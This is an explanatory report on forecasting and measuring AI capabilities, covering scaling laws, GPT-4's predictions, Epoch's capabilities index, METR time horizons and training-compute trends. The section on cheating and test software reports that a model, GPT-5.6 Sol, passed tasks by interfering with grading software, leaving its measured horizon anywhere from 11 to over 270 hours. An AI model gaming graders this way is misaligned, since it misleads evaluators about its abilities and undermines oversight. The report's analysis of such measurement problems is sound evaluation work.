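Du's work suggests that developers can forecast an ability better by first finding the loss at which it appears, then using their loss forecast to estimate how a larger model trained on the same text will do. This works only for abilities that have already begun to appear, because a threshold below the lowest loss reached so far can't be detected. Other developers can't use Du's figure of 2.2, because it depends on Du's training text and tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even across different architectures, if they are trained on the same text.

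A flat score is therefore weak evidence of a limit. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested two older families of open models with up to 30 billion parameters on mathematics questions from MMLU. Their accuracy stayed at 19–20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while their loss on the task fell by 31%. He calls this a ceiling but leaves open whether other models share it. The test had only 250 questions. Du's models scored at chance on MMLU until they had trained for long enough, so Marín's models may not have reached the point where scores start to rise.

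### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt to forecast a frontier model's abilities. OpenAI said tuning a model this large by trial and error was not feasible, so it wanted training methods that behaved the same way at every scale.

OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss on a sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a scaling law to the losses of small models trained with the same method and at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, using no results from that run. GPT-4's final loss was almost exactly what the scaling law predicted.

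OpenAI then tried to predict an ability. HumanEval is a set of small programming problems in Python, and a model passes a problem only if its program works, so this is an all-or-nothing test of the kind that Schaeffer's team would soon criticise. The company got around the difficulty by predicting the logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself:

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

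C is the training compute, and α and k are constants that OpenAI fitted to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Taking the logarithm turns a sharply bending curve into one that changes smoothly. If a program needs ten correct tokens, its pass rate is p^10, as in the table above, and the logarithm of that is ten times the logarithm of p.

Suppose a hundred times more compute halves the left-hand side of such a law. For a model that passes 10% of the time, that value is 2.30. With a hundred times the compute, it falls to 1.15, which is a pass rate of 32%. With ten thousand times the compute, it falls to 0.58, which is a pass rate of 56%.

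The method needs small models that succeed at least occasionally, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one whose chart OpenAI published. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

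This is evidence that developers can forecast some abilities across a thousandfold increase in compute. But OpenAI both made and graded the predictions, and it published detailed results for only one of the six groups of problems. The forecast also excluded the hardest problems, where a new model might have surprised people most, and GPT-4's most famous result, a simulated bar exam. GPT-4 scored in around the top 10% of test takers on that exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in around the bottom 10%.

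The same report contains a task on which extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction. The task, Hindsight Neglect, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. It asks whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a woman pays $10 for a 10% chance of winning $20, and she wins. The correct answer is still no, because on average she would get back only $2.

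*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the task is misleading because the model first sees several solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The rule "say yes if the person won" fits all of these examples but fails on the real question. Larger models may follow such a pattern more confidently and so do worse. Accuracy fell as OpenAI's earlier models grew, then rose with GPT-4. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than its predecessors.

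### Forecasting scores from other models

Researchers have since developed several ways to forecast benchmark scores, and they differ mainly in what they use in place of average loss.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast benchmark accuracy in two steps. They first predict a model's loss on the benchmark's answers from its parameter count and number of training tokens, then convert this loss into accuracy. Using loss on the task itself captures improvement on sums, which hardly affect average loss. They fit both steps to a "ladder" of small models and tested them on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion, both far beyond Hoffmann's ratio. Training the ladder took 1% as much compute as training the two target models. Errors were larger on benchmarks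 where the score fluctuated more during a single training run, so a developer can tell in advance which forecasts to distrust.

Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, infer a few underlying abilities from the benchmark scores of existing public models and use them to link compute to the score on a new task. This avoids training a series of models at different scales. But the method needs many models that score above chance, so it is of little help with a benchmark that nearly every model fails.

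Zhang's curves for the top 2% of models, which the team calls capability boundaries, are S-shaped, starting low, rising and then levelling off. For a base model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the team estimates that the best later training can reach 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Zhang and colleagues also tested the curves on newer models, but only at amounts of compute that the older models had already covered. The results therefore show that the curves stay accurate over time, but not that they can predict the performance of a model larger than any in the data.

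In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measure how well a model predicts each next token in an expert's worked solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the right steps. The team calculates 80 statistics from these predictions, such as how often the expert's token is the model's top prediction, and gives extra weight to rare tokens or to places where the model's predictions are uncertain. They then find the combination that best ranks models on benchmarks with known scores and apply it to other benchmarks. The experts in this study were three strong open models, and the team kept their incorrect solutions in the data.

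Hu's team trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast the rest of a training run from its first fifth. The network receives the model's early scores and 256,000 individual token probabilities, whereas a standard formula would use only their average. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is moderately good at everything and the other is excellent at some things and poor at others. The team trained NeuNeu on 144 runs of models with up to 1 billion parameters. Its 80% forecast ranges contained the actual score 78% of the time. But it needs data from a run that has already started, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to start one.

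None of these methods works well when all the small models score zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) handles this case by making the benchmark easier. It gives the model part of a correct solution, such as the first 30%, or the whole solution with most of the words hidden. With these hints, small models get some answers right, and their accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get longer. A longer hint has much the same effect as a larger model, so the team can fit one formula to both hint length and model size, then use it to predict a large model's accuracy without a hint.

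In their most detailed test, they fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP. Nearly all of these models scored close to zero on a set of school mathematics problems when unaided. For this forecast, they used a different kind of hint, in which a second model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. The formula predicted the score of a model with a thousand times more compute, 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law missed by 13 points, and by 12 even when it was fitted to models with up to 10^22 FLOP.

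| Work | What it predicts | Reported result | Result of a simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Accuracy of the largest model in a family | Median error of 4.3 points | 21 points, without hints |
| Hu and colleagues | Accuracy during the last four-fifths of a training run | Average error of 2.0 points | 3.6 points, from average loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | Score that 98% of models stay below | Share of models covered off by 2.2 points | 3.6 points, ignoring compute |
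| Patel and colleagues | Order of 18 models on unseen benchmarks | Rank correlation of 0.81 | 0.36, from loss on web text |

The table can't show which method is best, because each team predicted something different and chose its own comparison. Van Adrichem's team, for example, reported its main results only for benchmarks on which some of a family's models scored zero and others did not, which is where an ordinary scaling law works worst. Zhang's small gain over a method that ignores compute suggests that compute explains less of the difference between released models than one might expect from the smooth curves.

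The hinting method comes closest to solving the problem that Wei's team described, but it requires a correct solution to use as a hint. Mathematics benchmarks include solutions, but a safety team that wants to know whether the next model could design a new weapon does not have one and would have good reasons not to write one.

### How often the simple laws hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret.

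Small changes to an experiment could also change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of training text on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. One set looked better when they measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell irregularly in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean curve in another team's. The two teams trained models on some of the same text, but their experiments differed in details such as how many answers the model could choose from.

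These findings explain why a developer can't assume that a formula that worked on one benchmark will work on the next. The 39% figure comes from a single set of tasks and models, so it doesn't mean that the other 61% of abilities are unpredictable, and some of the irregular results may have simple causes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's models showed no trend only because their losses were too close together, and a trend appeared in the other team's wider range. Poor tuning may be another cause. In his 2026 study, Lourie trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and found no visible scaling law for loss when he tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but an accurate one when he tried 256. Any such noise in the small models carries over into forecasts of task scores, which add further noise.

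This helps explain OpenAI's success with HumanEval. OpenAI controlled the training method, chose a measure it expected to change smoothly, and left out the problems its small models couldn't solve.

### How later training separates models of equal compute

The discussion so far has assumed that pretraining determines a model's abilities. This was nearly true of GPT-4's exam performance, since the base model, before training on human feedback, did about as well on multiple-choice questions as the finished model.

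Later training now makes a much larger difference on some tasks than on others. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the best scores anyone had reached by training such models further. The base models were already close to those scores on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below them on difficult mathematics and on following instructions. Two developers could start from the same base model, with the same loss and pretraining compute, and end up with similar scores on MMLU-Pro but very different ones in mathematics.

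The difference is probably because long answers require many correct steps in a row. Suppose a mathematics problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 90% of the time, so it solves 35% of such problems. If reinforcement learning raised the rate to 97% per step, the model would solve 74%. A factual question has no such chain of steps, and if the model never learned the fact in pretraining, practice at answering questions will not teach it that fact.

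The effect of a prompting or training method can depend on model size. Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat direct answers only above about 10^23 FLOP of training compute. This technique later became standard for reasoning models. In one experiment, training on tasks phrased as instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Another team soon got the same instruction-following ability from much smaller models with a different design. A developer that tests a method only on small models can therefore reject one that would have worked on a large model.

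Zhang and colleagues often found that a base model trained with more compute scored lower than one trained with less. The best scores after later training rose much more consistently with compute. Compute therefore predicts the scores developers can eventually get from a model better than it predicts the model's scores at the end of pretraining. With 10^24 FLOP, Zhang and colleagues expect a best score of 54% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, though mathematics is the area where newer models kept scoring above their predicted curve.

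OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from tiny models because it trained them all the same way. If a developer invents a new kind of reinforcement learning after its small runs have finished, it has no earlier models to predict the result from and has to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

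## Measuring the size of a jump between generations

Benchmark scores from testing finished models are awkward for comparing one generation's improvement with another's. A benchmark registers progress only while models get some of its questions right and others wrong, and that period can be short. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. When its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. About 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), so even a much better model could add at most 2.4 percentage points.

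The two scores also come from different sets of questions. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. Such errors can make progress seem to stop. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and its developer may think the model has reached its limit. The errors probably explain little of the rise here, because the earlier score of 5% was far below any ceiling they could have imposed.

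Percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks, even when the questions are sound. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that over most of 2025 the best score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, and from about 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. These figures alone don't show which advance was larger. Epoch and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, have each built a scale meant to last longer than any single benchmark.

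### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes its formula from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

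The formula can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easier one and model B scores 73%, which puts B 10 points above A. B scores 27% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark is 10 points above B. Model C has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 50%, so C is 10 points above B and 20 above A.

Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together because it knows none of them in advance. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index. The calculation uses only scores, so an upward trend over time comes from the data and not from an assumption about release dates or compute. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. These two values are arbitrary, and only differences between models are meaningful.

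The same improvement can raise a model's score much more on one benchmark than on another because their slopes differ. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. By the same formula, an improvement from 167 to 177 would raise the ARC-AGI score only from 98.9% to 99.9%.

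Epoch's scores for five leading models show how unevenly progress has come. The last two columns are simple arithmetic on the others.

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain over the row above | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 4.2 | 3 |
| o1 (full version) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 12.7 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 7.3 | 11 |
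| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 17 | 16 |

Capabilities rose fastest from June to December 2024, when OpenAI's flagship was still a version of GPT-4. More than half of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Someone who waited for GPT-5 to judge how far AI had come since GPT-4 would have seen most of the gain late and might have credited it to the wrong model.

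The step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was 17 points, smaller than the 24-point step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But it took 13 months instead of 29, so the average gain rose from about 10 points a year to about 16. Which step counts as the larger improvement depends on whether one measures per generation or per year.

These rates depend on which models are chosen. Over six months, a two-point error in o1's score changes the annual rate by four points. An error of that size would not remove the steep stretch, which also appears in an earlier version of the index. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted that version to 179 models and 38 benchmarks using a different procedure. In their unscaled figures, progress was about 0.2 units a year before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, and 0.6 from o1 to GPT-5.

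Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model's ability. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A developer that concentrates on coding may therefore raise its models' index scores without improving them much at anything else. Ho and colleagues also suspect that the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them so far.

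Epoch AI warns that a model's score can shift slightly when new results come in, even if nobody has retested that model. Developers may also publish only their best results or tune their models to popular benchmarks. Epoch's own tests and independent leaderboards help correct for selective publication, but they can't fully correct for this tuning. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of it. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

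The choice of which models to include can also change the apparent pace. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based partly on internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks that someone using only public models could have argued for a single step up at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

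Epoch's public series shows no such doubling. It rose about 17 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and about 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Both results can be right, because Epoch's series follows whichever company is ahead, while Anthropic's follows one company. METR cautioned that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Ho's figures place Claude Opus 4 well behind OpenAI's o3 in 2025, so some of Anthropic's later speed may have been catching up. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

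### METR's time horizon

An index point has no everyday meaning. METR instead expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with answers that a computer can check.
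2. It hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It gives the model tools, such as the ability to run code, and has it attempt each task six times.
4. It fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length.

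The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^b)

where t is the length of the task, T is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. T is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve crosses 80%. Neither measures how long the model itself works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

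Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 50% horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 45-fold, or a doubling about every five months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

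The horizon depends on the tasks as well as the model. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models, so later sources give GPT-5 about three hours. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but a comparison between generations should still use figures from the same set of tasks.

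### What the slope implies about reliability

METR's original estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the task has to be 10.7 times shorter for the odds to become four times better. This gives the slope:

b = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.58

With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. This decline is gentle enough that the model still has about a one in three chance of completing a 16-hour task, which is more than three times as long as its 50% horizon. For the same reason, making a task slightly shorter improves reliability very little.

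GPT-5's original 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). The table compares the two models. METR estimated the values in the first two rows, and the others come from extending the curves.

| Chance of success | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 7 min |
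| 99% | 29 seconds | 7 seconds |

From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon more than doubled at a 50% success rate but grew by two minutes at an 80% success rate. People usually quote the first figure, but the second is more useful for judging how many more tasks they can safely hand over to the model.

The newer model's apparently lower reliability on short tasks in the last two rows more likely reflects the limits of a curve with only two adjustable numbers than a real decline. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, so these original figures illustrate the method better than they describe the models.

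Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is little evidence of reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. This is true over several years, but the table shows that it doesn't have to hold for any particular pair of models.

A model's 50% success rate at its horizon length is an average across tasks, and its chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model reliably completes can depend on it for those tasks more than the 50% figure suggests, but retrying won't help with the tasks it always fails.

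### When the long tasks run out

To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few failures to use in estimating its limit. METR estimated 12 hours, but Lee reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The low end is slightly below the roughly 6 hours estimated for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, while the high end would put Opus 4.6 years ahead of METR's earlier trend.

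In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Marcus points out that improvement could still be measured at 80% success. He is right, but a chart of 80% horizons would also run out of long tasks a few models later.

METR published a revised measurement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles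 every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, so they are less reliable than METR's own tables.

The ECI offers a rough check. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 would be 3.4 doublings, which would raise the time horizon from three hours to about 32, close to a working week. However, that rate comes from much weaker models.

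### Cheating and test software

A model can also pass a test without doing the task, for example by interfering with the program that marks its work. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. This decision has little effect on the result if cheating is rare, but for GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR got a time horizon of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model had cheated.

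Counting those runs as failures gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes gives the highest. Neither is clearly right, because a model that cheats on a task may have been able to complete it honestly, but nobody saw it do so. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The time horizon was therefore too uncertain to measure how much GPT-5.6 Sol had improved on its predecessor.

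The software around a model can also change its score substantially. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a model can work out the rules and goal of a small game without instructions. Human testers complete essentially all of the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with a version the foundation calls a provider adapter. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the adapter let the model keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard software erased it after each move.

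OpenAI reported only the higher score, from the adapter, in its launch announcement. That score may be a fair guide to what the model can do in a product that preserves its reasoning. The standard score is better for comparing models from different developers because every model is tested under the same conditions, although those conditions disadvantage a model that relies on its earlier reasoning. The difference between an older model's standard score and GPT-6 Astra's adapter score is not a sound measure of progress between generations, because the two models were tested under different conditions.

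Testers also choose how long a model may reason before it answers. On Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum setting but ties with its main rivals at 62 on the more moderate "xhigh" setting, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Its lead over GPT-6.2 Astra therefore depends on how much inference compute the user pays for.

### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

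Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to reveal much about the future of work. A computer has to be able to mark every answer, the model doesn't have to deal with other people or AI agents, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also thinks METR based its human completion times on a group of people that was too small and unrepresentative. METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks, and adds that its human times are probably too long because the people it hired knew less about each project than an employee would.

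These objections weaken claims about what a model can do more than they weaken comparisons between models. If every human completion time is three times too long, every time horizon is also three times too long, and the ratio between two generations stays the same. The ratio would be misleading if the error grew with task length, or if developers were improving their models mainly on work that a computer can grade.

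METR's November results suggest that models are still weak at work that requires judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where the developer can check answers automatically, as in coding and mathematics, so a time horizon based on such tasks probably overstates how much a new generation has improved at work that requires judgement.

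OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on its own research tasks rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

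In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support his first point. Its agents completed slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while METR's new 50% horizon is reportedly about a working week, more than ten times as long. METR's generous human completion times can explain only part of the difference.

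The evidence that the gap is growing is less clear. Naam relies on the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, which he finds is growing much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's agents improved quickly at lower success rates. In October they did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at that level of reliability had more than doubled in seven months.

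## Larger training runs and the other sources of gain

Until 2024, developers got most of their gains by training larger models on more text, and each success helped fund the next run. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after GPT-2, and reportedly about $10 billion more in January 2023, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

GPT-3's test scores kept improving with size up to the largest version OpenAI trained, so competitors had reason to expect higher scores from a larger model. Four other teams built one within two years, although the first, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, had only 3 billion more parameters than GPT-3.

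| Model | Announced | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
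| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Not published | Not published | about 2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Not published | Not published | about 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Not published | Not published | about 5 × 10^26 |

The figures down to PaLM are calculated from published sizes. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and compute, citing competition and safety, so the last three figures are Epoch AI's estimates. They are too rough to show how much more compute Grok 4 used than Grok 3.

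Several of these teams gave scaling results as a reason for their own runs. DeepMind's paper on Gopher cites Kaplan's power law and says GPT-3 confirmed it. Google described PaLM as a continuation of the work on scaling and concluded afterwards that the gains had not levelled off, which was an argument for training a still larger model. Microsoft and Nvidia pointed more generally to the success of earlier large models. xAI wrote that it expanded reinforcement learning for Grok 4 because of trends it saw while training Grok 3 to reason. AI21 Labs was the exception. It measured Jurassic-1 against GPT-3, but it drew on research into the best shape for a network and used 76 layers where OpenAI had used 96.

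Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it doubles every five months and grows a hundredfold in about 2.9 years. Training compute increased about 22-fold in the 23 months between GPT-4 and Grok 3, which matches this rate almost exactly. The average from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was closer to fourfold a year.

Training costs have risen more slowly than compute because chips have improved. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.4 per year, and put the figure for GPT-4 at about $40 million. If compute and cost both kept growing at their estimated rates, a run with a hundred times the compute would cost about twelve times as much.

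Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Much of that money goes to answering users' requests and running experiments, so it is a poor guide to what a single training run costs. xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, was the largest operating AI data centre in September, according to Epoch AI's ranking.

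No public compute estimate appears to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so outsiders can't tell whether the fivefold rate still holds.

### GPT-4.5 and the limits of size

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. It was not a reasoning model, so its results were fairly clear evidence of what additional pretraining could achieve. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported 62.5%, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o and 15.0% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and GPT-4o 9.3%, but o3-mini scored 87.3%.

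GPT-4.5 knew much more than o3-mini but was far worse at mathematics, and it cost 68 times as much per input token. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, found it slightly better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. Within two months of its release, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw the model from its API.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, counting all stages of training, than it had used for GPT-4.5. Epoch argues that OpenAI did so because it could gain more by expanding reinforcement learning on a smaller model, and lacked the time and chips to do the same on a very large one. Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary, because a developer that had expanded reinforcement learning as far as it could would again want a larger base model.

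### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first widely used model trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. The method doesn't require human-written solutions, but it needs problems whose answers a computer can check.

The cleanest way to measure the gain from further training is to test the same base model before and after it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published such a comparison in January 2025, in which reinforcement learning alone raised its base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later reported that this training and the additional training for its R1 model cost $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it had reported for the base model. Neither figure includes failed experiments or staff.

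The effect of inference compute is easier to isolate, because a tester can vary how much the same model computes per question. OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with one attempt each. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when it used a scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts. The second gain was about as large as the first but took roughly sixteen times as many attempts. The developer pays for training once, but the user pays for the extra attempts on every question.

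Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI later found an acceleration on three of four capability measures and again credited reasoning models. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer answers, because developers introduced the two together.

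The compute used for reinforcement learning grew quickly at first because it started from so little. OpenAI used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1. A tenfold increase raises total compute only modestly while reinforcement learning is a few percent of the total, but once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run more than five times larger. xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as already on the scale of pretraining.

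### Getting more from the same compute

Better methods can also produce an equally good model with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency and usually measure it by fitting a scaling law with an extra term for the year. If a model from 2023 reaches the same loss as one from 2022 with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied this to more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, three years of better methods are equivalent to about 23 times more compute, with a range from 6 to nearly 150 times across the interval. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a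 year, or 64-fold over three years.

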